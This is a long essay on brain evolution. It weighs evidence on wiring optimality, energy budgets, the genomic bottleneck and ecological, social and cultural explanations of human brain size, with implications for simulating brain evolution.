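Eighty thousand bits is 10 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text, and it includes every change in the body as well as the brain. Worden supposes that brain design might gain a tenth of a bit per generation. That would give 10 million bits over the 100 million generations since the first animals with complex eyes. The last 80,000 generations would have added 8,000 bits, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that total. Worden allows for faster change in our ancestors and still gets at most a few per cent. He infers that the human brain is mostly a larger primate brain, with more circuits but very few new kinds of circuit, and that language must have used abilities that already existed.

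Worden also uses this arithmetic against the theory that a single genetic event within the last 200,000 years gave humans the mental operation behind grammar. He estimates that if the operation took 24 bits of new design, the chance of its appearing in a population of 10,000 was about 1 in 2,000. But 200,000 years is 8,000 generations. If each generation had that chance independently, the event would be likely to happen several times, so the calculation doesn't rule the theory out.

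The wider inference has a similar weakness, because it depends on a limit of around one bit per generation, which Hledík and colleagues have shown does not always hold for sexual species. Their ceiling of 48 million bits would allow an extensively redesigned brain. Worden may well be right about the brain, but the evidence has to come from comparing human brains with those of other primates.

A small amount of new design could produce a large change in ability. A mutation that lets brain cells divide for longer takes very little information, but it could enlarge a learning system that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Someone rerunning evolution from simple animals would spend most of their effort evolving that older system. At Kimura's rate, selection accumulated about 4,000 times as much information between the start of the Cambrian and the growth of the human brain as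 it has since.

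## How much of the brain's form selection explains

No theorem guarantees that natural selection makes an organ as good as it could be, so anyone who thinks it did so for part of the brain has to show it by measurement. Most attempts start from the fact that nerve fibres take up room and that an animal has to eat more to build and maintain them. Other things being equal, an animal whose brain does the same job with less fibre should leave more offspring.

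### How to test a claim of optimality

A biologist first states which quantity selection is assumed to have minimised or maximised, what selection could not change, and which alternatives were available. The biologist then measures the animal to see whether it has the form these assumptions predict.

Suppose an animal has three clusters of nerve cells, A, B and C, in a row behind its nose, each one unit from the next. A and B each need a fibre to the nose, and B also needs one to C. The six possible orders of the clusters can be compared by total fibre length, with the connections and the three places held fixed.

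| Order from the nose | Nose to A | Nose to B | B to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A C B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B A C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B C A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C B A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C A B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The predicted order is A B C. If the real animal had a different order, the biologist couldn't tell from that alone whether selection had fallen short or the test had left out something important, such as a reason to keep A away from the nose.

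A part can look badly placed even when the whole layout is the best possible. Someone who studied only B and C in this example would think the best order wasteful, because moving B to the front would cut the fibre those two need from 3 units to 2. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002) use a similar example to explain this in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*.

### Wiring in worms, cats and monkeys

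Most of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* lie in 11 clusters called ganglia. There are 11!, or about 40 million, ways to arrange them. Cherniak's group computed the fibre length for each arrangement, and none needed less than the real one. Smaller groups of ganglia looked less well optimised. For four neighbouring ganglia, two of the 24 possible orders would need less fibre than the real one.

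Nobody could measure the fibres in a mammal's cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) well enough to repeat this, so Cherniak and colleagues counted the pairs of connected areas that did not touch. For 17 visual areas in macaque monkeys, fewer than one layout in a million had a lower count than the real one. For 39 areas in cats, they drew 300 billion random layouts and found none better, but a simple genetic algorithm quickly found some that were.

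They reply that the cat's cortex has 57 areas, so these 39 could look imperfect even if the whole were perfect. That may be right, but until someone maps the whole cortex, the same reply could be used to excuse almost any result.

Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, used a program to search for layouts that needed less wiring. It repeatedly swapped the positions of three randomly chosen components, at first accepting some swaps that lengthened the wiring so that it wouldn't stop at a layout that no single swap could improve. It reduced total wiring by 32 per cent among 95 areas of macaque cortex, and by 48 per cent in the worm *C. elegans*, where it moved single neurons instead of whole ganglia. When the program could exchange only cortical areas of similar size, it still reduced the wiring by 12.5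 per cent.

They also tried every swap of two cortical areas, and 29 per cent of these shortened the wiring, so the monkey's layout is not even a local optimum for wiring length. Yet when they rearranged the areas at random, as Cherniak's group had done with the cat, the wiring always got at least 14 per cent longer. Each random layout moved more than 85 areas at once, and the harmful moves outweighed any useful ones. Beating billions of random layouts is therefore weaker evidence of optimality than it sounds.

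The two results for the worm are compatible, because its ganglia can be in the best order while many individual neurons are not in the best places. In *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) found a closer match for individual neurons by also counting their links to sense organs and muscles, whose positions they held fixed. Their calculation placed most of the 279 neurons they studied close to their real positions. They suggested that some of the exceptions do jobs the original quantity had left out, with some helping to guide growing fibres in the embryo and others serving as command neurons, which control movement.

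Kaiser and Hilgetag propose that long fibres are worth the resources they use because they let signals cross the brain in fewer steps. Each step adds delay, and a single synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) may fail to pass on a signal more than half the time. The average number of steps was close to the minimum possible in both animals, but it was also close to the minimum in randomly wired networks of the same size, so this is poor evidence that selection favoured short paths.

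Many researchers now describe brain layout as a compromise between minimising wiring and communicating efficiently. *The neuroanatomical organization of the hypothalamus is driven by spatial and topological* does so for a small region deep in the brain. This account is plausible but hard to refute, because if researchers can choose how much weight to give each goal after seeing the layout, many layouts will look like good compromises.

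### Tests on complete wiring maps

Microscopy has since produced connectomes, maps of the connections between individual neurons, for the whole fly brain and for small pieces of mouse and human brain. Salova and Kovács (2025), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, kept every connection in such maps but shuffled the neurons' positions. The wiring became about twice as long in the fly, three times as long in the mouse and more than six times as long in the human sample, because real neurons mostly connect to nearby ones. Selection for short wiring would produce this pattern, but so would growing fibres that connect to suitable cells they meet early on.

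In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (October 2026), Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested how well the fly's wiring works. They joined its connectome to a model of its eye and trained the combined model to tell circles from stars and to judge which of two colours had more dots. Training could change the strength of existing connections but couldn't add new ones. They then trained rewired versions the same way.

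Rewired versions that kept the fly's mixture of short and long connections did slightly but consistently worse than the real wiring. Freely rewired versions, which used far more wire, did better, scoring 70 per cent at sorting shapes against the fly's 64, where guessing would give 50. Versions that used exactly as much wire as the fly, but in fewer and longer connections, also did better. So the fly's wiring did best only among versions with the same mixture of lengths, and selection could presumably have changed that mixture. However, Correig-Fraga and colleagues gave signals only three steps to get through the network, which favours long connections, and the task was to sort shapes such as stars and circles, which flies didn't evolve to do.

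### The brain's energy budget

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates where the energy for signalling goes in rodents. It attributes 47 per cent to action potentials, the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres, and 34 per cent to the effects of glutamate, a signalling chemical, on the cells that receive it. Keeping cells ready to fire took 13 per cent. If every neuron in the cortex fired one more pulse per second, 100 grams of grey matter would use an extra 145 millilitres of oxygen an hour.

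Signalling takes a lot of energy, and this favours sparse activity, in which only a few neurons fire at once. Suppose a group of n neurons has to represent at least 100 things, each by a different set of k active neurons. There are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such sets. If a resting neuron uses 1 unit of energy and an active one uses 10, the group uses 10k + (n − k) units.

| Active at once (k) | Neurons needed (n) | Total cost |
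|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 109 |
| 2 | 15 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 37 |
| 4 | 9 | 45 |

The arrangement that uses the least energy has two active neurons out of 15, or 13 per cent. With one active neuron per item, the group needs too many cells, and with four it sends too many signals. The figure of 10 units of energy for an active neuron is invented, and the answer depends on it. If an active neuron used only 2 units, the best arrangements would be three active neurons out of ten or four out of nine. From their own estimates, Attwell and Laughlin predicted that no more than 15 per cent of neurons should be active at once.

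*Synapses*, a 2022 review, explains that the original energy estimates relied on measurements from the giant nerve fibres of squid, which waste more energy per pulse than the insulated fibres of vertebrates. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that synapses use the most energy in corrected calculations. The energy argument for sparse activity still holds, because synapses also use energy when neurons fire, but the figure of 15 per cent depends on the accuracy of the energy estimates. An upper limit is also an easy prediction to satisfy, and sparse activity may have other uses, such as keeping memories from interfering with one another.

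*Principles of Neural Design* (Sterling and Laughlin, 2015) turns such constraints into rules, including "Minimize wire", "Sparsify" and "Send at the lowest acceptable rate". The last rule saves space because a fibre that carries twice as many pulses generally has to be about twice as thick, which gives it four times the volume. Two slow fibres can therefore carry as many pulses as one fast fibre in half the space. Rules like these explain many features that would otherwise look arbitrary, although biologists found some of the rules by studying the same brains they are meant to explain.

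### How primates pack their neurons

Among rodents, species with bigger brains tend to have bigger neurons that lie further apart. Among primates, neuron size varies less with brain size, so a large primate brain contains many more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight would. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected in a primate brain of its size.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that estimated glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent and was unrelated to how densely the neurons were packed. A brain with ten times as many neurons therefore needs roughly ten times as much glucose, whatever its size. Biologists had previously assumed that larger neurons each use more energy.

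The dense packing of neurons in primate brains is evidence about the constraints on selection, but it isn't a test of optimality, because nobody had calculated beforehand how dense the packing should be. It suggests that our ancestors inherited dense packing from earlier primates, so later selection for human intelligence did not have to produce it.

### Inherited layouts and rules of growth

The light-sensitive cells in a vertebrate's eye lie at the back of the retina, behind the nerve cells that process their signals. Light has to pass through those nerve cells, and their fibres leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. Squid and octopuses, whose eyes evolved separately, have the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, and the way it folds puts the light-sensitive cells at the back. Reversing the order would take many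 changes, most of them useless or harmful until the rest were in place.

Adaptationists, who expect that most complex traits were selected for their effects, reply that the arrangement has advantages. The light-sensitive cells sit against a layer of tissue that renews them, long supporting cells guide light through the retina, and the nerve cells at the centre of human vision are shifted out of the light's path. These features show that selection improved the eye within its inherited layout. They are much weaker evidence that selection would have favoured this layout over the squid's if both had been available.

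Nerves can also follow inherited detours. The nerve to a mammal's voice box runs from the brain into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe, the detour adds several metres. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a direct route, and the detour lengthened as necks evolved. The wiring tests described above would miss this kind of waste because they measured straight-line distances between cells.

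Development also links the sizes of different brain parts. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked Regularities in the Development and Evolution of Mammalian Brains*, compared 131 species and found that the size of the whole brain closely predicted the sizes of most of its parts. They proposed that when embryonic growth lasts longer, the parts whose neurons form late grow the most. Selection for one ability could then enlarge regions that had little to do with it. Critics note that some parts have changed size independently, and argue that parts which grow together may do so because they work together. Both processes probably operate, so a region's large size is not by itself evidence that selection favoured what that region does.

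Knowing how a nervous system grows doesn't fully explain its wiring either. According to *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, neither the need to keep wiring short nor the sequence of cell divisions that produced each neuron can by itself explain which of the worm's neurons connect.

### Chance and by-products

Some energy savings are too small for selection to preserve. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Suppose a mutation saves 0.05 per cent of the brain's share, and make the generous assumption that each 1 per cent saving in the body's energy leads to 1 per cent more offspring. The mutation's advantage is then one in 10,000, so small that chance would have mattered about as much as selection in our ancestors' population. Adaptationists can accept this, because random changes may leave an organ slightly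 wasteful but are very unlikely to build an intricate one that works.

By-products are a more serious difficulty. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) described the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorated these spaces in the cathedral of San Marco so well that a visitor might think the building was designed around them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake with organisms by dividing an animal into traits, inventing a use for each, and trying another explanation whenever one failed.

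The branching of neurons may be a case of this. If fibres minimised their total length, they would only split in two, and the three parts at each split would lie in one plane and meet at equal angles. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks*, found that 17 per cent of branching points in human neurons split three ways, and that the angles vary widely. Their data fit better if fibres minimise surface area. Thin side branches should then often leave thick ones at right angles, and in human neurons more than nine in ten of these side branches end at a synapse.

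Blood vessels, corals and tropical trees branch in similar ways, so the sprouts on neurons probably result from how living things grow thin tubes with little material. Neurons then use the sprouts to reach their neighbours. Gould and Lewontin might have objected that surface area replaced length as the quantity to minimise only after length had failed to explain the branching. But minimising surface area also led to new predictions, which Meng and colleagues checked in six kinds of network. It explains only the details of branching, and total lengths in these networks were on average 25 per cent above the minimum.

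The biologist John Maynard Smith had already answered part of the general complaint in 1978. He argued that biologists use optimality models to test their assumptions about what selection favoured and what it could not change, not to test whether nature optimises, so revising those assumptions after a model fails is ordinary science. This defence is fair, but it means that a run of successful models can't show how much of the brain is optimal, since researchers have mostly applied them to features where they expected an answer.

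By-products of selection matter a good deal for intelligence. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and for most of that time few could read, so selection is very unlikely to have built a part of the brain for reading. Yet in people who learn to read, roughly the same patch of the visual cortex comes to respond to written words. An adaptationist would say that selection built the machinery for recognising shapes and learning speech, and that reading is a new use of it. The same may be true of algebra. Selection would then explain the learning machinery much better than it explains the particular things people do with it.

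### The genomic bottleneck

Selection acts on a brain only through the genome, which cannot contain a full description of the brain. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections, and identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits.

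- listing every connection: 10^14 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits
- the whole genome: 3 × 10^9 DNA bases × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

Even if every base were used only to specify wiring, the human genome would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm's genome, by contrast, could hold its wiring thousands of times over, because its roughly 7,000 connections need only about 8 bits each, or 7 kilobytes in all.

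The calculation shows that our genome doesn't list the brain's connections, but it overestimates how much information a working brain requires. It counts the information needed to specify one exact wiring diagram, although a vast number of other diagrams would work just as well. Identical twins, for example, can both think even though their fine wiring differs.

The genome instead holds rules for growth and learning. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire up a grid of any size, though only a simple one. The cortex seems to reuse a similar small circuit many times, and the areas for sight and hearing have much the same wiring.

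Such rules can still produce quite specific behaviour. Some closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Other abilities are partly innate. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but they have to learn each map from experience.

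Zador explains the mixture of innate and learned abilities by comparing two imaginary species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay only for things the genome could not have anticipated, such as where the fruit trees are this year.

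Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful, because fitting the instructions into a small genome favours general rules that work in new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up, models evolution and learning as two nested loops joined by such a bottleneck, and reports that it guides networks towards simple, reusable circuits. As evidence that our genome could have been larger, Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, since very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences. Selection may also have used only a small part of our genome's capacity. By Kimura's estimate, it has accumulated about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian, a sixtieth of what our genome could hold.

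### What someone evolving a brain would have to evolve

Anyone hoping to evolve a brain on a computer would therefore do better to mutate a compact program for growing the brain than a list of its connections. In a grid of 1,000 neurons with four outgoing connections each, a single mutation can give every neuron a fifth connection if the genotype contains a rule that sets the number. With a list, the same change takes 1,000 separate mutations, each with an effect too small for selection to act on. Changing a rule can also do damage everywhere at once, so the program needs ways to apply different rules in different places, as real genomes do.

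A compact program is still hard to find. An engineer can infer from the bottleneck what kind of program to search for, but that doesn't answer Lin's objection that nobody can specify a search space in which small improvements lead to such a program.

The program also needs an environment to learn from, because much of what an adult brain contains is not encoded in the genome. Even basic wiring can depend on experience. A kitten that grows up with one eye covered never sees properly with that eye, though the eye itself is healthy.

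An engineer could avoid the bottleneck by copying a parent's learned connections into its offspring, which animals cannot do. AI developers do something similar when they start training on a new task from an existing network. Copying spares the offspring from relearning what the parent learned, but it also removes the pressure to find short, general rules. Zador thought that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. The AI systems that proved major theorems in 2026 are evidence against this, at least for mathematics.

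Some of the brain's other constraints may be worth keeping even though computers don't share them. One is the limit on the number of connections, which an engineer might drop because simulated connections take up no room in a skull. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to recognise patterns, and in some runs they also selected for fewer connections. The networks from those runs tended to divide into separate modules, and they adapted faster when the task changed than networks selected for performance alone.

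## What selected for human intelligence

Someone building a simulated world has to decide what its inhabitants would need intelligence for, but nobody is sure why our own ancestors evolved it. Their brains tripled in size over about four million years. Biologists offer three main kinds of explanation, which overlap: food was hard to get, other people were hard to deal with, or there was more and more worth learning from others.

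Nearly all the evidence concerns brain size, because skulls preserve little else about the brain. Size is an imperfect guide to intelligence. *Homo naledi*, an extinct human relative, had a brain less than half the size of a modern human's. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* (2025) argues that the species shared some complex behaviour with larger-brained relatives, though other archaeologists dispute the evidence.

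### Why large brains rarely pay

Richard McElreath (2018) writes in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that "most organisms are brainless but thriving." Brains use a lot of energy. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) puts the upkeep of brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, compared with 30 for most of the rest of the body, so a 1.3-kilogram brain needs about 270 kilocalories a day. A mutation that made it a tenth larger would need another 27 kilocalories a day, even during famines, and would spread only if the extra tissue brought in more food than that or helped in some other way.

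Growing the brain also takes a lot of resources. A human brain reaches its full size by about the age of ten, long before the body does. McElreath describes a proposal that this early brain growth delays the body's growth, keeping the child small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer.

The benefits also come late, because a brain has to learn before it is much use. Suppose a skill takes three years to master. If half the animals in a population die each year, only one in eight lives long enough to use it. If 5 per cent die each year, 86 per cent live that long.

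Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues showed the trade-off directly by breeding guppies for relatively large brains (cited in González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025, *Why did the human brain size evolve?*). The large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring, but the females among them survived better when predators were present.

### Food or company

Leaves are easy to find, but ripe fruit appears in scattered trees for a few weeks at a time, so a monkey that eats fruit benefits from remembering where and when to look. Fruit also supplies more usable energy than leaves, which helps to fuel the brain. A link between eating fruit and having a large brain could therefore mean that finding fruit takes intelligence, that fruit provides the energy a large brain needs, or both.

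Living in a group makes different demands. A group of five has 10 pairs of animals who might be allies or enemies, and a group of 50 has 1,225. In 1998 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with larger groups had a larger neocortex (most of the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain. According to Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, this work made the social brain hypothesis the consensus view.

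In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size and that measures of social life did not. Most later studies give both some role. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that brain size was linked most consistently to ecology, particularly diet, but also found some links to social life. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

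Researchers disagree partly because they measure brains differently. A gorilla has a much bigger brain than a capuchin monkey, but the capuchin's is bigger relative to its body. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, which reviews 44 studies, finds that social measures tend to correlate with absolute brain and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Results also depend on which part of the brain is measured. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024), primates that travelled further each day, presumably for food, had larger brains on every measure. Population density, a rough proxy for social demands, mattered about as much as travel for one region at the front of the brain but much less for the brain as a whole.

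The social brain hypothesis has less support outside primates. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) covers 1,886 species and reports that brain size varied with how birds foraged and how they developed. Social bonds and territories also had effects, but in the opposite direction to what the hypothesis predicts.

None of these correlations establishes a cause. Living in large groups may favour large brains, or animals whose brains grew for some other reason may be able to manage larger groups. Correlations also can't explain why human brains reached about 1.3 kilograms rather than half or twice that, so some researchers turned to models.

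### Networks that play cooperation games

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), McNally, Brown and Jackson tested whether social life could favour larger brains. They evolved populations of 50 small neural networks that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another. In each round, two cooperators got a payoff of 6 each and two defectors got 2 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for each node (artificial neuron). Mutation could add or remove nodes, up to ten for computing and ten for memory. A network with no nodes always made the same move.

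A simplified version shows when memory is worth paying for. Suppose each pair plays ten rounds, and a "reciprocator" starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. It pays 0.2 per round for the memory this takes. The average payoffs are:

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 5.8 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Defector | 2.5 | 2 | 7 |
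| Unconditional cooperator | 6 | 1 | 6 |

A single reciprocator does badly in a population of defectors. Once reciprocators make up more than about 8 per cent of the population, they do better than the defectors and spread. When the defectors have gone, memory no longer helps, so unconditional cooperators, who avoid the 0.2 deduction for memory, take over. Defectors can then return and exploit them.

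The evolved networks went through similar cycles. Selection for more nodes was strongest while cooperation was spreading from a low level. McNally and colleagues also found an arms race, in which complex strategies selected for other complex strategies. Some networks cooperated at first and then cheated, which gave an advantage to networks that could detect cheats. Friendly reciprocators drove this race only when cooperation was already common in the prisoner's dilemma, but at every level of cooperation in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator gains something even if its partner doesn't cooperate.

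Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) give some independent support in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*. They compared 164 strategies in evolving populations and found that those with long memories outperformed many that did well in ordinary two-player contests.

So the benefits of a larger brain in dealing with partners can outweigh its disadvantages. But the networks had at most 20 nodes and made only one kind of decision, so the experiment could not show an arms race continuing to anything like human intelligence. It also measured intelligence by the number of nodes in the networks, not the quality of their decisions.

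### Learning from other people

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) treats brains as stores of useful knowledge, whether about food, tools or other people. One co-author, Joseph Henrich, is a leading advocate of the view that culture drove human brain evolution. Copying someone usually takes less effort than making a discovery. If people copy well, culture becomes cumulative, and knowledge builds up until it includes techniques that no individual could invent in a lifetime, such as removing the poison from a plant. A larger brain can hold more of this knowledge, and larger, better-informed groups produce more of it.

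In their simulation, the chance of dying before reproducing is

d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is brain size, a is the knowledge stored in it (never more than b), and λ is how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment. With λ = 1, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying if the brain is empty and 9 per cent if it is full. Now suppose a child is born with a brain of size 60 but can learn only 50 units from its elders. Its chance of dying is 16 per cent. Even if it filled the whole brain, the figure would be 13 per cent. Larger brains therefore spread in this model only because knowledgeable individuals have more offspring and knowledgeable groups grow larger.

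The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals who learned everything for themselves, and ran for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five to six million years of human evolution. Brain size could evolve, and so could the tendency to copy, the tendency to learn from adults other than a parent, and skill in choosing whom to copy. Under some conditions, brains, knowledge and groups grew together, and childhood lengthened to allow more learning.

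Those conditions were narrow. Copying had to be accurate. Without new discoveries, a group that keeps 75 per cent of its knowledge each generation has 24 per cent left after five generations, while one that keeps 95 per cent has 77 per cent left. The environment also had to reward knowledge. And reproduction had to be shared fairly evenly, because when a few individuals had most of the offspring, the group lost the variety that makes copying worthwhile.

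The simulation reproduces known links between brain size, group size, social learning and long childhoods. This supports the model only modestly, because the links were already known and other accounts also predict some of them. The model also assumes that knowledge raises fitness without specifying what the knowledge is about, so it can't show whether the demands of finding food or those of social life selected for intelligence.

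### A model that counts energy

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to predict brain and body size in kilograms. In their model, genes control how each female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills for obtaining more energy. The program searches for a pattern of growth that no mutant can beat.

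Energy limits how much she can remember. With the values in González-Forero's later paper, a 1.28-kilogram brain uses about 400 megajoules a year, and half of that goes to these skills. Remembering a terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year, so an adult can maintain about 4 terabytes.

She uses her skill on four types of challenge. Her chance of success is c / (c + d), where c is the competence her skill gives her and d is the difficulty.

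| Challenge | Whose skill helps | What sets the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological, such as foraging alone | Hers | The environment |
| Cooperative, such as foraging with a partner | Hers and her partner's | The environment |
| Competition between individuals | Hers | One rival's competence |
| Competition between groups | Hers and her partner's | Two rivals' joint competence |

In the version of the model that fits humans, c = e^(0.6 × skill) and the environment's difficulty is 1.15. A woman working alone succeeds 74 per cent of the time with 2 terabytes of skill and 91 per cent with 4. A woman competing against an equally skilled rival succeeds half the time, however much both have learned.

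For two partners, the model multiplies their skill levels and takes the square root. If both women have 4 terabytes and one learns a fifth terabyte, their combined skill rises only to about 4.5. She bears the whole burden of the extra terabyte but gets less than half the benefit, so selection favours relying on the partner's brain.

González-Forero and Gardner used a model to find the mixture of challenges that best reproduced the brain and body size of an adult woman. That mixture was 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. These percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, not of brain growth. The ecological challenges enlarged the brain, while cooperation and competition between groups made it smaller. With ecological challenges alone, the model produced brains and bodies the size of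 those of Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than ours.

Competition between individuals could enlarge brains in some versions of the model, but it left bodies too small. When competition was common, growth could bring so little benefit that individuals stopped growing and bred early instead.

Human-sized brains also appeared in the model only when extra skill kept bringing benefits as a young person learned. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because people can go on learning from what others know. If so, their result supports an explanation based on hunting and gathering with know-how passed down from others, and it counts less against the cultural account than against the social one. However, McElreath points out that the model does not include cultural learning, so the link to culture is speculative, and that some predictions are sensitive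 to details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction.

The comparison also favoured ecology, because González-Forero and Gardner chose nine of the model's settings partly for producing human-like growth when all the challenges were ecological, then kept those settings fixed while trying mixtures that included social challenges. The fit to adult sizes is less impressive than it looks, since the search adjusted three proportions to match two numbers.

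### Growth through a genetic correlation

In a 2024 paper, González-Forero follows the same model step by step through evolutionary time. Adult brain mass evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although brain size has no direct effect on fitness. Everyone has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs.

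Mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to raise fertility later in life, because of how they affect development. If a mutation directs more of a girl's energy to her brain, for example, she has fewer ovarian follicles as a teenager, but she learns more, obtains more food as an adult and can support more follicles at 30. Because of this genetic correlation between brain size and later fertility, selection for later fertility also enlarges the brain.

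For brain size at age a, the rate of change is proportional to

Σ L(a, j) × S(j), summed over every age j

S(j) is the strength of selection for follicles at age j, and L(a, j) measures how far mutations that enlarge the brain at age a also add follicles at age j. In an example with only two ages, selection is 3 for early follicles and 2 for late ones. If L is −1 for early follicles and +2 for late ones, the sum of S × L is (3 × −1) + (2 × 2) = 1, and the brain evolves to be larger. If skill brings in less food, L for late follicles might be only +1. The sum is then (3 × −1) + (2 × 1) = −1, and the brain evolves to be smaller, although selection on follicles hasn't changed.

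With this one fitness rule, the model produced the approximate brain and body sizes of seven species in the human line. Which sizes evolved depended on the mix of challenges, how quickly the returns to learning diminished and how partners' skills combined. The results also depended on the ancestor's body size. Under the conditions that produced human-sized brains from a large-bodied ancestor, a small-bodied one evolved to have no brain.

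González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a by-product, like the decorated spaces in San Marco. They concede that the model's assumptions about survival and fertility rule out direct selection on brains. Most biologists would probably say that a brain has been selected for if it helps its owner get food and so have more children. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, write that human brains "evolved by natural selection to mediate adaptive behavior". The two positions are closer than they sound, because when González-Forero also counts indirect effects, selection favours larger brains for much of the run. By the end it slightly favours smaller ones, but the brain doesn't shrink, because genes control growth at each age rather than brain size itself.

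The model only partly matches the fossil record. Its adult sizes are roughly right, and larger-brained species take longer to finish growing their brains, as expected. But *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that may have been ancestral to both us and Neanderthals, reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years of the start, much earlier than in the fossil record. The brain of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus, swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling.

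### What to reward

Together, the two papers imply that a fitness function need not reward brain size directly. It could reward energy or offspring and penalise each neuron. The simulated world would then have to be hard enough for skill to matter, and offer enough to learn that more skill kept helping. Selecting directly for brain size could produce larger brains, as it did in guppies, but in a simulation it would reward idle neurons as readily as useful ones.

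Rewarding candidates for beating equally clever rivals carries a different risk, since all of them use more resources while their average success rate stays at one half. McNally's networks avoided this because their games were not purely competitive. Two networks that recognised each other as cooperators raised their payoff from 2 to 6, which could make up for the resources their nodes used. A designer who wants social intelligence should therefore include partners worth cooperating with as well as opponents.

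Even a good rule may fail from the wrong starting point, as it did with the small-bodied ancestor. The González-Forero models also represent skill as a single quantity, measured in terabytes. They can show when storing more skill is advantageous, but not whether the same conditions would produce reasoning or only a very good memory, such as for the locations of fruit trees.

### Recent evidence from skulls and genes

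Steady selection for larger brains should produce a consistent trend in skulls. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared six patterns of evolution using measurements of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. For the main change in braincase shape on the line to modern humans, random drift received 96 per cent of the statistical support and gradual directional selection 4 per cent. For braincase size, the best-supported pattern was fluctuation around a constant average.

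This is weaker evidence against selection than it sounds. Only six groups of skulls represent the line to modern humans, and so few data points give a simple model an advantage. Selection that kept changing direction could also look like drift. On the Neanderthal line, when Hubbe and Harvati left out early *Homo* or merged the Neanderthal groups, models of movement towards an optimum or short bursts of change fitted the data better. Still, the study is evidence against steady selection for larger brains over two million years.

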